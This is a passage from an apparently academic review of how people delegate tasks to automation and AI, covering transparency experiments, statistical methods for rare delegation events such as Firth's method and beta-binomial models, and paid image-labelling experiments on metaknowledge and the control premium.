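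High transparency did not prevent misuse, in which people accept wrong recommendations. People with the 90% Recommender rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations when they could see the full calculation and 67% when they could not. People with the 65% Recommender rejected 76% of its wrong recommendations when they could see the full calculation.

Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people check less carefully when they expect the automation to be right. This is plausible, but the gap between 65% and 76% is uncertain because the 90% Recommender gave each person at most 12 wrong recommendations in 120 missions, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.04. The experiment also did not record where people looked, so they may have read the explanations without understanding them.

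### Effects on workload

In several of the vehicle experiments, longer explanations made the work feel easier. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, people also decided faster with high transparency, averaging 13.5 seconds instead of 18.0. They had to choose a vehicle and check the Recommender's information whatever the level of transparency, and the high-transparency display did part of the calculation for them.

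The format probably helped too. Gegoff and colleagues used symbols and bar graphs, and suggest that the written explanations in other experiments were slower to take in. In Lehman's experiment, students had to look away from the joystick task to read written explanations on a screen. Lehman also describes an experiment by Chen, Campbell and colleagues (2015) in which more transparency increased mental demand and frustration.

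Participants in the four vehicle experiments in the table had no second task. The results therefore show that an explanation can make the task it explains easier, but not that operators will have time to read it while doing something else. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, earlier research suggests that transparency does not offset the accuracy people lose when they do other tasks at the same time or are under severe time pressure.

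### When people choose how much to see

An operator who can ask for an explanation only when it seems useful should waste less time reading. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in both their experiments. In the first, people previewed each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty and then chose low or high transparency. In the second, they started with low transparency and could click to increase it at any time.

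People chose high transparency on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it appeared immediately and added little clutter. Of the 88 people in the second experiment, 21 never asked for it, 12 asked for it on every mission and 55 asked for it on some.

In the first experiment, people rated the missions on which they chose high transparency as harder (5.5 out of 10, against 3.9 for the others). But they chose it about as often when a mistake would greatly reduce their bonus (40% of the time) as when it would reduce it less (37%). Perhaps they did not expect the explanation to prevent mistakes. The difference in bonus may also have been too small to matter to them.

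People were no more accurate when they could choose high transparency than when they always had it. In the first experiment, they accepted 91% of correct advice when they could choose and 92% when they always had high transparency. They also rated their workload higher when they could choose, though not in the second experiment. Tatasciore and colleagues could not tell whether the explanations helped on the missions where people asked for them, because those missions were probably harder.

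Letting people choose whether to see more information may save time compared with making them read all of it. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who could ask for more information did so on 68% of trials. This group decided faster than people who had to step through all the information, and was about as accurate.

An operator deciding whether to delegate could use an optional explanation in the same way. But making explanations optional also makes their effect harder to measure, because the people and tasks with explanations will differ from those without.

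### Reasons and complacency on a convoy route

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* that explanations can sometimes help people reject wrong advice, although the vehicle experiments might suggest otherwise. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated landscape while a software agent recommended route changes. Wright and colleagues studied complacency, which participants showed when they accepted a wrong recommendation.

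In the first experiment, participants had information about events on their current route but not on the alternative. They were less complacent when they could see the agent's reasoning. When the display also included information that was hard to interpret, they became more complacent again, performed worse and adjusted their trust in the agent less well. Lehman describes this extra information as a timestamp. A participant who learns when a report arrived still has to work out whether it is too old to matter.

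In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. Seeing the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. Participants given the ambiguous extra information performed worse and decided faster, which suggests that it still encouraged complacency. They may have stopped trying to assess the recommendation and accepted it.

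Wright and colleagues conclude that the effect of showing an agent's reasoning depends on what else the operator knows. This may explain why explanations did not help people reject wrong advice in the vehicle experiments, where the map already showed everything needed to check the Recommender. Similarly, participants in the second convoy experiment already had information about both routes, whereas in the first convoy experiment the agent's reasons gave participants information they lacked.

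The convoy results also show that the number of lines in an explanation is a poor measure of transparency, because one extra detail can undo the benefit of the reasons before it.

### Why better-judged agreement need not mean more delegation

An explanation can make a task easier for the operator to do themselves, which reduces the benefit of delegating it. Suppose a correct choice of vehicle is worth 10 points and the automation is right 80% of the time. An operator who keeps the task is right 85% of the time and takes 18 seconds with a short explanation, or is right 90% of the time and takes 13.5 seconds with a full one. Each second of freed attention is worth 0.1 points, delegating subtracts 0.5 points, and the operator does not monitor the automation afterward. Gegoff and colleagues measured the times, and the other numbers are invented.

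| | Change in performance from delegating | Attention freed | Handover | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | −0.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 | +0.8 |
| Full explanation | −1.0 | 1.35 | 0.5 | −0.15 |

The operator should delegate after the short explanation but keep the task after the full one, because the full explanation lets them do it better and faster themselves. An experimenter who counted only handoffs might conclude that the full explanation had failed.

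A good explanation should also reduce delegation to poor automation. In the earlier example, where the automation was weak on one task in five, an operator who had delegated everything would delegate only 80% of tasks after reading the explanation. If other operators had delegated too little, the same explanation might raise their rate, and the average across operators might not change.

Lehman's design could have detected such opposite effects, because the two groups had aids of different reliability. But for the effects to appear, the text would have had to help students tell the aids apart, and students knew how reliable their aid was before they started.

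The timing of an explanation also matters. Someone deciding whether to accept advice needs to know whether it is right in this case, while someone deciding whether to delegate needs to know how well the automation will do on work it has not done yet. In Lehman's experiment, a student who delegated the first image also handed over the next four, so even a perfect explanation of the first judgement would have covered only one of the five images.

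The automation's confidence may be better suited to delegation, because people can read it before they start a task. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 67 of the 131 students saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned that these labels meant 90% and 60%. When it was highly confident, they accepted more advice and decided faster, but they also rejected less of its wrong advice. The labels made no overall difference to accuracy.

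The labels might have been more useful if the students could have delegated. Suppose the Recommender is highly confident on half the missions, and an operator is 80% accurate on every mission. If the operator delegates everything, overall accuracy is 75%. If the operator delegates only the missions on which the Recommender is highly confident, overall accuracy is 85%, and the operator does only half the missions. The operator does not need to know the reasons for each recommendation, as long as the confidence labels are accurate.

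Explanations could also increase delegation gradually, because an operator who checks the automation's reasoning and repeatedly finds it sound may eventually stop checking and delegate the task. Gao and Lee's model allows for this, and the link between belief and delegation in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* is consistent with it.

The vehicle experiments could not show such an effect, because people had to make every decision themselves. Researchers could test for it by letting people practise with explanations that reveal errors and then choose whether to delegate similar missions. They would need to measure the delegation rate separately for missions the automation does well and missions it does badly, since a useful explanation should raise the first rate and lower the second.

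## What rare delegation does to the statistics

When people seldom delegate, researchers have few delegations to use in working out what affects the choice. This makes some standard errors larger and others smaller, and makes several common statistical tests unreliable. Some studies that found no effect on delegation could therefore have missed a large one.

### Which standard errors grow

The standard error of a delegation rate is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of independent choices. As p falls below 50%, the standard error shrinks more slowly than p does, so it grows as a fraction of p.

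Researchers who use logistic regression compare log-odds instead. The standard error of the log-odds is √(1/(np) + 1/(n(1−p))), where np is the expected number of tasks delegated and n(1−p) is the expected number kept. When delegation is rare, the first term is much larger than the second, so precision depends almost entirely on how many delegations the researcher observes.

The table shows both standard errors for 200 independent choices.

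| Delegation rate | Expected delegations | Standard error of the rate | As a share of the rate | Standard error of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 0.035 | 7% | 0.14 |
| 5% | 10 | 0.015 | 31% | 0.32 |
| 1% | 2 | 0.007 | 70% | 0.71 |

At a delegation rate of 1%, the estimated odds of delegating are imprecise, even though the standard error of the rate is less than one percentage point. A 95% interval for the odds would run from about a quarter of the estimate to four times the estimate.

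Whether rare delegation makes an effect harder to detect depends on how researchers express the effect. An odds ratio is the odds of delegating in one condition divided by the odds in another. The next table shows how many independent choices per condition a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Change in delegation rate | Percentage points | Odds ratio | Choices needed per condition |
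|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 5 | 2.11 | About 430 |
| 50% to 68% | 18 | 2.11 | About 115 |
| 50% to 55% | 5 | 1.22 | About 1,560 |

Detecting an odds ratio of 2.11 takes almost four times as many choices when delegation is rare as when it is common. A rise of five percentage points takes fewer choices to detect when delegation is rare, but a rise from 5% to 10% doubles the rate, which is a much bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50% to 55%. *Mirror symmetry and aging*, a study of visual perception, treats an odds ratio of 1.68 as small and 3.47 as medium, so 2.11 would fall between small and medium.

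### Repeated choices by the same people

These calculations assume independent choices, but in most experiments each person chooses many times. Someone who delegated the last task is more likely than other people to delegate the next one, so ten choices by one person are less informative than one choice by each of ten people.

The design effect measures this loss. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of choices per person and ρ is the correlation between choices by the same person. If 20 people make ten choices each and the correlation is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 200 choices give about as much information as 36 independent ones. At a delegation rate of 5%, the standard error rises from 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points, or from 0.32 to 0.76 on the log-odds scale.

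Studies need more people when delegation is rare. If each person works in only one condition and makes ten choices, detecting a rise in delegation from 5% to 10% takes about 240 people per condition, or 2,400 choices. Detecting a rise from 50% to 68% takes about 63 people per condition.

Clustering also makes it common for people never to delegate. If the delegation rate is 10% and choices are independent, about 35% of people would delegate nothing in ten choices. If the correlation between a person's choices is 0.5, the share rises to 74% under a standard model of clustered choices (the beta-binomial, described below).

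### Lehman's null results

In Lehman's tank search, men delegated 7% of the time on average and women 13%, which gives about 11% for all 61 students. The standard deviation across students was about 19 percentage points. If these figures are shares of each student's twelve blocks, the correlation between one student's choices was about 0.3 and the design effect was about 4.2. In that case, the 732 blocks provided about as much information as 174 independent choices.

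The test for an effect of reliability (p = 0.93) implies that delegation rates differed by only about half a percentage point between students with the 60% and 90% reliable aids. But the 95% interval extends about 10 points in either direction, so the result is compatible with a delegation rate of 6% for one aid and 16% for the other, though not with a gap of 20 points.

Lehman also reports that the test of reliability had an "observed power" of 0.051, meaning a 5.1% chance of detecting a true effect as large as the one observed. Observed power adds no information beyond the p-value, because researchers can calculate one from the other. The size of effect the study could have detected is more useful. With this much variation between students, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 13 or 14 points, which is larger than the average delegation rate.

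Lehman repeated the analysis without outliers, which he defined by their distance from the median. More than half of the students never delegated, so the median was zero and only students who delegated could be outliers. The degrees of freedom fell from 59 to 49, which means the second analysis left out ten students. These ten were among the 26 who ever delegated, and they accounted for roughly three fifths of all delegation.

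When the students who delegated most were excluded, the rest delegated 7% of the time to the 90% reliable aid and 3% to the 60% reliable aid, and the p-value for reliability fell from 0.93 to 0.08. This change shows how much the result depended on a few people. It is not good evidence that reliability matters, because the analysis left out the people who delegated most. Researchers should remove such people only if there is independent evidence of a problem, such as a misunderstood instruction or a computer fault.

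The analysis of how quickly students delegated covered only the 26 who delegated. They took about 7 seconds on average, and the aid's reliability had no significant effect on this time (p = 0.70). If these students were split about evenly between the two aids, a true difference of two and a half seconds would still fit the data. The two groups also may not have been comparable, because an aid's reliability can affect who delegates to it.

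### Vogl and colleagues' null result

When the 24 Army aviators could choose, they used automation an average of 15% of the time with the opaque display and 9% with the transparent one. The standard deviations, 28 and 20 percentage points, were about twice the averages. A few heavy users could produce that much variation. If 18 aviators never used automation and six used it 60% of the time, the average would be 15% and the standard deviation about 27 points.

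The uncertainty about the six-point difference depends on how similarly each aviator behaved with the two displays. If the two shares were uncorrelated, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 20 points with the transparent display to a rise of about 9. If the correlation was 0.8, it runs from a fall of 13 to a rise of 1. These intervals are rough because the data are so skewed, but the transparent display could plausibly have cut voluntary use by more than half or left it unchanged.

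Vogl and colleagues' main test of transparency (p = 0.75) is even less informative about aviators' choices, because it averaged the voluntary and forced blocks. The difference between the displays went in opposite directions in the two blocks, so the averages were close, at 10.5% with the opaque display and 11.5% with the transparent one.

A separate test of whether the display's effect depended on the kind of handoff gave p = 0.12 after correction for seven tests, or about 0.02 before correction. Even a clear result would not have shown that the display changed aviators' choices, because the difference in the forced blocks contributed to the result. Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that a sample of 24 limits their study's power.

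### Averages and the arcsine transformation

Both studies used analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the differences between conditions with the variation within them. ANOVA assumes that this variation is about equal in every condition. But *The arcsine is asinine* (Warton and Hui, 2011) explains that the variance of a proportion is p(1−p)/n, where p is the underlying rate and n is the number of choices, so the variance depends on the rate. If each person makes twelve choices, chance alone produces about five times as much variance at a delegation rate of 50% as at 5%.

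Lehman noted that the delegation data were far from normally distributed, but relied on ANOVA being robust to this. Warton and Hui agree that such methods tolerate non-normal data, but warn that they are sensitive to unequal variances. After Lehman removed the outliers, the standard deviation was 13 percentage points with the 90% aid and 7 with the 60% aid, and the data failed a test for equal variances.

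ANOVA on proportions can also produce confidence intervals that extend below 0% or above 100%. It usually ignores how many choices each proportion is based on, so a person who delegated one task out of two counts the same as a person who delegated six out of twelve. *Analysis of categorical data from biological experiments with logistic regression* describes this problem in counts of moving animals.

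The traditional remedy is to replace each proportion with the arcsine of its square root. The variance of the transformed value is roughly 1/(4n) whatever the delegation rate, as ANOVA requires, where n is the number of choices per person. But this approximation fails when delegation is rare. With twelve choices per person, it gives a variance of 0.021. The true variance is about 0.029 at a delegation rate of 5% and 0.009 at 1%.

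The transformation also can't separate people who have the same score, so the 35 students who never delegated to Lehman's aid were still tied afterward. Transforming the scores did not change which results were significant.

Warton and Hui recommend logistic regression instead. They simulated several comparisons, including 5% against 10%, and found that logistic methods detected real differences more often, partly because these methods also produced more false positives in small samples. After correction for this, logistic regression that allowed for extra variation between groups of choices still usually had 5% to 15% more power in those samples.

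*Is the ArcSine transformation so asinine in the end?* defends the transformation and argues that logistic regression produces far too many false positives. Warton and Hui's simulations support this criticism for analyses that ignore clustering. When Warton and Hui accounted for clustering, the false-positive rate still reached 11% with three groups of choices per condition, but was between 5% and 7% with twelve. The criticism therefore justifies modeling clustering and being careful with very small samples, but it doesn't justify returning to ANOVA.

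Logistic regression is for counts, such as six delegations in twelve opportunities, but Vogl and colleagues measured a continuous proportion, the share of time that automation is on. For such data, Methods Blog's *Stuck between Zero and One* (2019) recommends beta regression, which models proportions without transforming them. Standard beta regression can't handle shares of exactly 0% or 100%, so researchers need an extra component for people who never use automation.

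### When large effects look insignificant

Logistic regression estimates the difference in log-odds between conditions. Most software then reports a Wald test, which divides this estimate by its standard error. A larger ratio should indicate stronger evidence of an effect, but when events are rare it can indicate weaker evidence.

As a rate approaches zero, the estimated difference in log-odds grows, but its standard error eventually grows faster. The Wald statistic then falls, so a very large effect can appear insignificant. *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests* (Yee, 2020) analyses this problem.

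Suppose people make 100 independent choices with each of two displays and delegate 25 of them with the first. The table shows what happens as delegation becomes rarer with the second. The likelihood ratio test compares how well models with and without a difference between the displays fit the data. The table gives the square root of its statistic so that readers can compare it with the Wald statistic.

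| Delegations with the second display | Difference in log-odds | Standard error | Wald statistic | Likelihood ratio statistic (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.85 | 0.51 | 3.59 | 4.11 |
| 3 | 2.38 | 0.63 | 3.77 | 4.75 |
| 1 | 3.50 | 1.03 | 3.39 | 5.56 |
| 0 | Infinite | Infinite | Undefined | 6.18 |

The Wald statistic is lower for one delegation than for three, although one delegation is stronger evidence of a difference. The likelihood ratio statistic keeps rising as delegations become fewer. Yee shows that it does not have the Wald statistic's problem in comparisons like this one, and Warton and Hui also recommend it over the Wald test.

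### Complete separation and Firth's method

The last row of the table shows separation, in which a condition perfectly predicts the outcome for some or all of the choices. Separation is complete when everyone delegates in one condition and nobody does in the other, but it also occurs when nobody delegates in one condition and only some people do in the other. Geroldinger, Blagus and colleagues (2022) explain in *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* that separation is more likely with strong effects, small samples and rare outcomes.

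Suppose six of 30 people delegate with one display and none of 30 do with another. Logistic regression searches for the difference in log-odds that makes these data most likely. A difference of 5 fits better than 4, 6 fits better than 5, and so on without limit, so the best estimate is infinite, though the software eventually stops at some large number.

According to *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization*, that number depends on the program's stopping rule, and the standard error grows towards infinity. A Wald test will then give a p-value close to 1, whereas Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability of such an uneven split directly, gives p = 0.02. Researchers may not notice, because software doesn't always warn them.

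Firth's method gives a finite estimate by adding a penalty to the log-likelihood, the measure of fit that logistic regression maximises:

penalised log-likelihood = ℓ(β) + ½ log |I(β)|

Here ℓ(β) is the ordinary log-likelihood for the coefficients β, and |I(β)| is the determinant of the information matrix, which reflects how precisely the data would determine the coefficients. As a coefficient approaches infinity, the penalty term falls without limit, so the best estimate is always finite.

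With only two conditions, the method is equivalent to adding 0.5 to each of the four counts. In the example, the counts become 6.5 who delegate and 24.5 who don't with one display, and 0.5 and 30.5 with the other, which gives an odds ratio of about 16. This estimate is still very imprecise, and researchers should report an interval based on the penalised likelihood instead of a Wald interval.

The added half-people pull predicted rates towards 50%. In the example, the average predicted delegation rate is 11.3%, although only 10% of people delegated. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (2021) proposes adjusting the model's intercept until the average prediction matches the observed rate, which leaves the odds ratio unchanged.

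Researchers can also collect more data until at least one person has delegated in each condition. *Bring More Data!* found that this works adequately but less efficiently than applying Firth's method to the original sample.

Firth's method treats choices as independent, so it doesn't account for repeated choices by the same person. Geroldinger and colleagues tested three extensions that allow for such clustering. All three produced estimates much more often than the ordinary method for clustered data, with similar or better accuracy.

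Separation can also affect analyses of how long people take to delegate. In simulations in *On estimation for accelerated failure time models*, ordinary estimation failed in 26% of samples of 50 people, 80% of whom never had the event, and in 10% of samples of 100 people. Firth's method gave finite estimates even when very few people had the event.

### Models for people who rarely or never delegate

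A mixed logistic model gives each person their own tendency to delegate:

log-odds of delegating = b₀ + b₁ × condition + uᵢ

The term uᵢ is person i's departure from the typical person, and the model assumes these departures are normally distributed. The model allows for clustering and can handle people who never delegate. But its coefficients describe a typical person, whose delegation rate may be quite different from the average rate. If b₀ is −4 and the standard deviation of uᵢ is 3, the typical person delegates 1.8% of the time, while the average rate across everyone is about 12%. Researchers should therefore report predicted average rates as well as odds ratios.

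A beta-binomial model instead draws each person's delegation rate from a beta distribution, which can place most people near zero and a few much higher. It has only two parameters, the average rate and the correlation between choices by the same person. With the values estimated above for Lehman's students, an average of 11% and a correlation of 0.3, the model predicts that 57% of students would never delegate in twelve blocks, which matches the observed 35 of 61.

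This match suggests that the students who never delegated may not have been a separate group who would always refuse. A student with a 5% chance of delegating in each block has a 54% chance of never delegating in twelve blocks. Some students did refuse on principle, according to their comments, but the counts alone aren't enough to tell how many.

A hurdle model estimates separately whether a person ever delegates and how much people delegate once they have started. This is useful if a display might persuade more people to try the automation without affecting how often existing users delegate. In Lehman's study, 43% of students delegated at least once, and those students delegated about 27% of the time.

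However, a hurdle model would still have given imprecise estimates. The 95% interval for the difference between the two aids in the share of students who ever delegated would be about ±25 percentage points. The other part of the model, which estimates how much those students delegated, would be based on 26 people.

Bayesian models combine the data with a prior, which describes how plausible different values were before the experiment. A weak prior allows a wide range of values but makes extreme estimates less likely. For example, a researcher might give the difference in log-odds a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. This prior puts 95% of its probability on odds ratios between about 1/19 and 19, and it keeps the estimate finite when nobody delegates in one condition. Firth's penalty is equivalent to another weak prior, called the Jeffreys prior.

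With few delegations, the choice of prior can noticeably affect the result, so researchers should choose it in advance and show results for several priors. A more elaborate model can't add information that the data lack. In *Arcsine‐based transformations for meta‐analysis of proportions*, Lin and Xu (2020) warn that when proportions from several studies are combined, both mixed and Bayesian models may fail to reach a stable answer with fewer than about ten events.

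### When nobody delegates

If nobody delegates, the estimated rate is zero and so is its usual standard error. This wrongly suggests that the researcher knows the rate exactly. It is more useful to ask how high the true rate could be without making zero delegations surprising.

If the true delegation rate is p, the probability of no delegations in n independent choices is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. If operators never delegate in 60 independent choices, the true rate could still be nearly 5%.

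The upper limit is much higher when the choices are not independent. If six people make ten choices each and the correlation between choices by the same person is 0.5, the 60 choices carry about as much information as 11 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 24%. If one person makes all 60 choices, the limit applies only to that person.

A Bayesian analysis gives similar limits, but they depend on the prior. For 60 independent choices with no delegations, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an upper limit of 4.8%. The Jeffreys prior gives 3.1% because it places more weight on rates near zero.

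### Designing experiments with more informative choices

The most direct remedy is to collect more independent choices, usually by recruiting more people. If the correlation between the same person's choices is 0.5, 20 people making ten choices each provide the equivalent of 36 independent choices. Asking each person for 50 choices raises that number only to 39, while recruiting 40 people to make ten choices each raises it to 73. But experienced pilots and plant operators are hard to recruit in large numbers, so researchers may have to use students or online participants, who have less training and less at stake.

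Researchers can also have each person work in every condition, so that lasting differences between people cancel out. This works less well when many people never delegate, because their delegation rate is zero in every condition. Only 26 of the students in Lehman's study could show an effect of transparency on delegation.

Returning the task to people more often gives them more chances to delegate, but makes the experiment less like work in which one handover lasts for hours. People also have to spend more total effort on handing over the task, which may discourage them from delegating.

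A pilot test can show whether people delegate often enough for the planned analysis. If they almost never do, researchers can make the handover easier or the other work more demanding before the main experiment, aiming for a delegation rate well away from 0% and 100%. But the adjusted task may no longer resemble the job of interest, and an effect found at a rate of 50% may not apply where operators rarely delegate.

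Small pilot tests can also mislead. Lehman's pilot study overestimated how willing students would be to delegate. If 20 people make ten choices each in a pilot test, the delegation rate is 30%, and the correlation between choices by the same person is 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 45%. Researchers should plan for the lower end of this range.

Payoffs can make delegation worthwhile. Paying Lehman's students for accuracy on both tasks would have given them a reason to delegate the search when it interfered with steering. But people playing for points may delegate tasks they would keep if they were responsible for someone's safety. A payment scheme also sets how much each task matters, which operators at work often have to judge for themselves.

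Finally, researchers can ask people for the threshold at which they would delegate. For instance, a person could see a list of reliabilities from 50% to 100% and mark the lowest at which they would hand over the search. The experimenter would then draw one reliability at random and carry out the person's choice for it, which gives the person a reason to answer honestly. Thresholds distinguish someone who would delegate at 85% reliability from someone who would delegate only at 99%, even though both keep the task when the aid is 70% reliable.

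Suppose thresholds average 85%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a better display lowers the average to 80%. With a 70% reliable aid, the delegation rate would rise from about 7% to 16%. Detecting this rise from one yes-or-no choice per person would take about 180 people per condition, while detecting the change in thresholds would take about 63.

However, a person filling in a list compares reliabilities calmly and one at a time. An operator in the middle of a busy task may not know the automation's reliability or may not think of delegating. Researchers could check whether this difference affects delegation by letting some of the same people delegate unprompted during the task and comparing their choices with the thresholds they gave.

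## Paid experiments that compare people's choices with the best choice

Lehman's experiment set no monetary penalty for missing a tank or letting the marker drift, so researchers couldn't calculate how often the students should have delegated. Experimental economists avoid this problem by paying people for results. If a correct answer earns 5 cents whether the person or the automation gives it, and the researcher knows how accurate each is, the researcher can calculate which choice earns the most and how much people lose by choosing something else.

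The best choice depends on what people know. Someone who knows only that an AI is more accurate than they are on average should delegate every task, while someone who can also tell which tasks they are good at should keep those and delegate the rest. With hindsight, a researcher can calculate the score from assigning each task to whichever of the two got it right, but people could match that score only if they knew in advance exactly which tasks they would get wrong.

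### Delegating pictures to an AI

In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. They asked them to label 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten possible labels for each. People earned 50 cents for taking part and 5 cents for each correct answer.

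One group of 154 people could also press a button to delegate a photograph to an image-recognition AI, and they earned 5 cents whenever it was right. They knew the AI's overall accuracy but never saw its answers, so the experiment measured delegation rather than compliance.

Fügener and colleagues also tested the reverse arrangement, in which the AI delegated to people. For each photograph, the AI estimated the chance that its own answer was right. It kept that answer if the estimate was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and otherwise used a person's answer.

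| Arrangement | Correct answers | Earnings at 5 cents each |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% | $3.59 |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% | $3.70 |
| AI alone | 77.0% | $3.85 |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% | $4.35 |
| Best assignment in hindsight | 89.9% | $4.50 |

People who could delegate earned 15 cents less than they would have by delegating every photograph. They also took almost an hour on average, when pressing the same button 100 times would have taken a few minutes. Under the cost-benefit rule, the time saved is another reason to delegate. But some workers may have worried that delegating everything would look like shirking, and the payments don't reflect that.

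The AI delegated much better than people did. Its confidence scores averaged 76.9% and it got 77% of the photographs right, so the scores closely matched its overall accuracy. Only three of the 146 people paired with it brought the combined result below what the AI achieved alone.

### Poor knowledge of one's own ability

In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, the published version of the work, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) blame people's poor results on a lack of metaknowledge (knowing what one knows). Their evidence comes mainly from a second experiment, in which 453 people rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked, another was advised to delegate whenever their certainty was below 4, and for a third the computer applied that rule automatically.

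The last column of the table shows each group's estimated accuracy if it had delegated the same number of photographs at random. The estimates assume that people would have got 71.7% right by themselves, as in the first experiment.

| Group | Photographs delegated | Correct answers | Correct with random delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% | 72.4% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% | 73.5% |
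| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% | 73.5% |

Explaining the rule more than doubled the delegation rate but raised accuracy by only two percentage points, which could be due to chance. Even the group that had to follow the rule did no better than the AI alone. Most of the gap between 74.8% accuracy and the 89.9% possible in hindsight therefore came from delegating the wrong photographs rather than too few.

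People had some knowledge of their own ability. When people in the free-choice group labelled a photograph themselves, they were right 43% of the time at the lowest level of certainty and 52%, 68% and 87% of the time at the next three levels. All three groups also did better than random delegation would have. But for the 41 difficult photographs, which fewer than 70% of people had labelled correctly in the first experiment, average certainty did not predict how many people would be right.

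That analysis compares averages across people, so it may understate what each person knew. For example, a dog owner and a birdwatcher are certain about different photographs, and averaging their ratings hides this. We can fairly conclude that people's self-knowledge was too coarse for them to delegate well, but not that they had none.

In a later experiment, Fügener and colleagues showed 141 people their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer after every photograph. These people delegated 12.4% of photographs, almost the same as the 12.0% in a group without feedback, and half of them delegated no more than one photograph in 100. They got only 54.4% right, while the AI got 77%, so they could have earned about $1.13 more by delegating everything. Poor self-knowledge explains this less well than it explains the earlier results, because people only needed to notice that the AI was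 usually more accurate than they were to see that delegating everything paid more.

Fügener and colleagues conclude that people were not reluctant to use the AI, because they delegated far more once they had a rule to follow. But the researchers also suspect that some people in the enforced group overstated their certainty to stop the computer from delegating for them, which suggests some reluctance. Carelessness may also have affected the results. Accuracy was much lower in the feedback experiment than in the earlier ones, and the least accurate person got 7% right, which is what random guessing might produce.

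In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) gave people information about the AI, about the kind of data in the task, or both, before they decided which cases to delegate. The information significantly improved the joint performance of people and AI, and how it changed delegation depended on the kind of information given.

Joint performance can improve just because people delegate more often. Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and people pick the cases to delegate at random. Raising the delegation rate from 20% to 60% then raises accuracy from 72% to 76%, although people are no better at telling which cases suit the AI. The comparison with random delegation in the table above would show how much of the benefit of contextual information comes from choosing cases better and how much from delegating more.

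### Distrust of machines

In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two paid laboratory experiments, one about hiring and the other about forecasting. Each participant decided separately whether to delegate to an AI agent and whether to delegate to a human agent. Participants underused both, even when they knew that the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. This suggests that they didn't keep tasks because they distrusted machines, since they would then have delegated more readily to an equally good person.

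Distrust of machines can't explain why people also underused the human agent. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that people generally prefer to make their own decisions. But overconfidence would produce the same pattern, because people who overrate themselves will underuse any agent. Telling participants about the agents' performance makes overconfidence less likely but doesn't rule it out, since some may have accepted that the agent was better than most people and still thought of themselves as an exception.

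People delegate readily in some tasks. TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* describes an experiment in which people chose between lotteries or let an algorithm choose for them. From the start, most were happy to delegate to an algorithm that maximised the expected payout. Noticeably fewer delegated to one designed to predict what they would have chosen. Both algorithms made the choice for people, so a general dislike of giving up control can't explain the difference. People seem to have cared about what the algorithm was designed to do, and perhaps about whether they could understand it.

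Distrust can also come from experience with a different task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 people used what appeared to be one AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The experimenters had scripted its answers, so its accuracy on each task was fixed. When people's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher.

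Within each task, new evidence shifted people's beliefs roughly half as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. For example, if someone believes that an AI is 80% accurate and gives that belief as much weight as ten observed answers, then seeing the AI get five out of ten right should lower their estimate to 65%, because 8 + 5 = 13 successes in 20. Someone who moves half as far will still believe it is 72.5% accurate.

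Slow learning leads people to rely too little on an AI that is better than they expected and too much on one that is worse, so it leads to under-delegation only if people start with low expectations. Carrying beliefs from one task to another isn't necessarily a mistake, although the paper treats starting afresh as the rational response. A system that is good at grammar may well be better than average at planning travel, and a sensible user would take that into account.

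The experiment counted people as delegating if they accepted the AI's output instead of acting independently, which is closer to compliance. Its results on self-confidence are also unclear. According to the abstract, more self-confident people relied on the AI less, even if they held the same beliefs about its accuracy, but the introduction reports that self-confidence made no difference once beliefs were taken into account.

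### What people will pay to keep control

To separate overconfidence from a liking for control, researchers need to know what people believe about their chances. The reference entry *Control premium* describes an experiment by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) that separated the two. Participants bet either on themselves or on another person to answer a quiz question correctly. They bet on themselves in 65% of decisions, although, given their beliefs about both people's chances, doing so in 56% would have maximised their earnings.

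Overconfidence can't explain this difference, because people who overrate their own knowledge also have a higher figure for the best choice. On average, participants were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control, which is called the control premium.

A premium of that size would explain some of the choices in the photograph experiments. If the AI is right 77% of the time, someone willing to give up 12% of their earnings for control should keep a photograph when they have a 68% chance of being right, as people did at the second-highest certainty. Keeping one with a 43% chance would mean giving up 44% of their expected earnings. The AI was probably less accurate on photographs that people found hard, so they would have given up less in both cases, but a desire for control alone is unlikely to explain why people kept photographs when they were nearly guessing.

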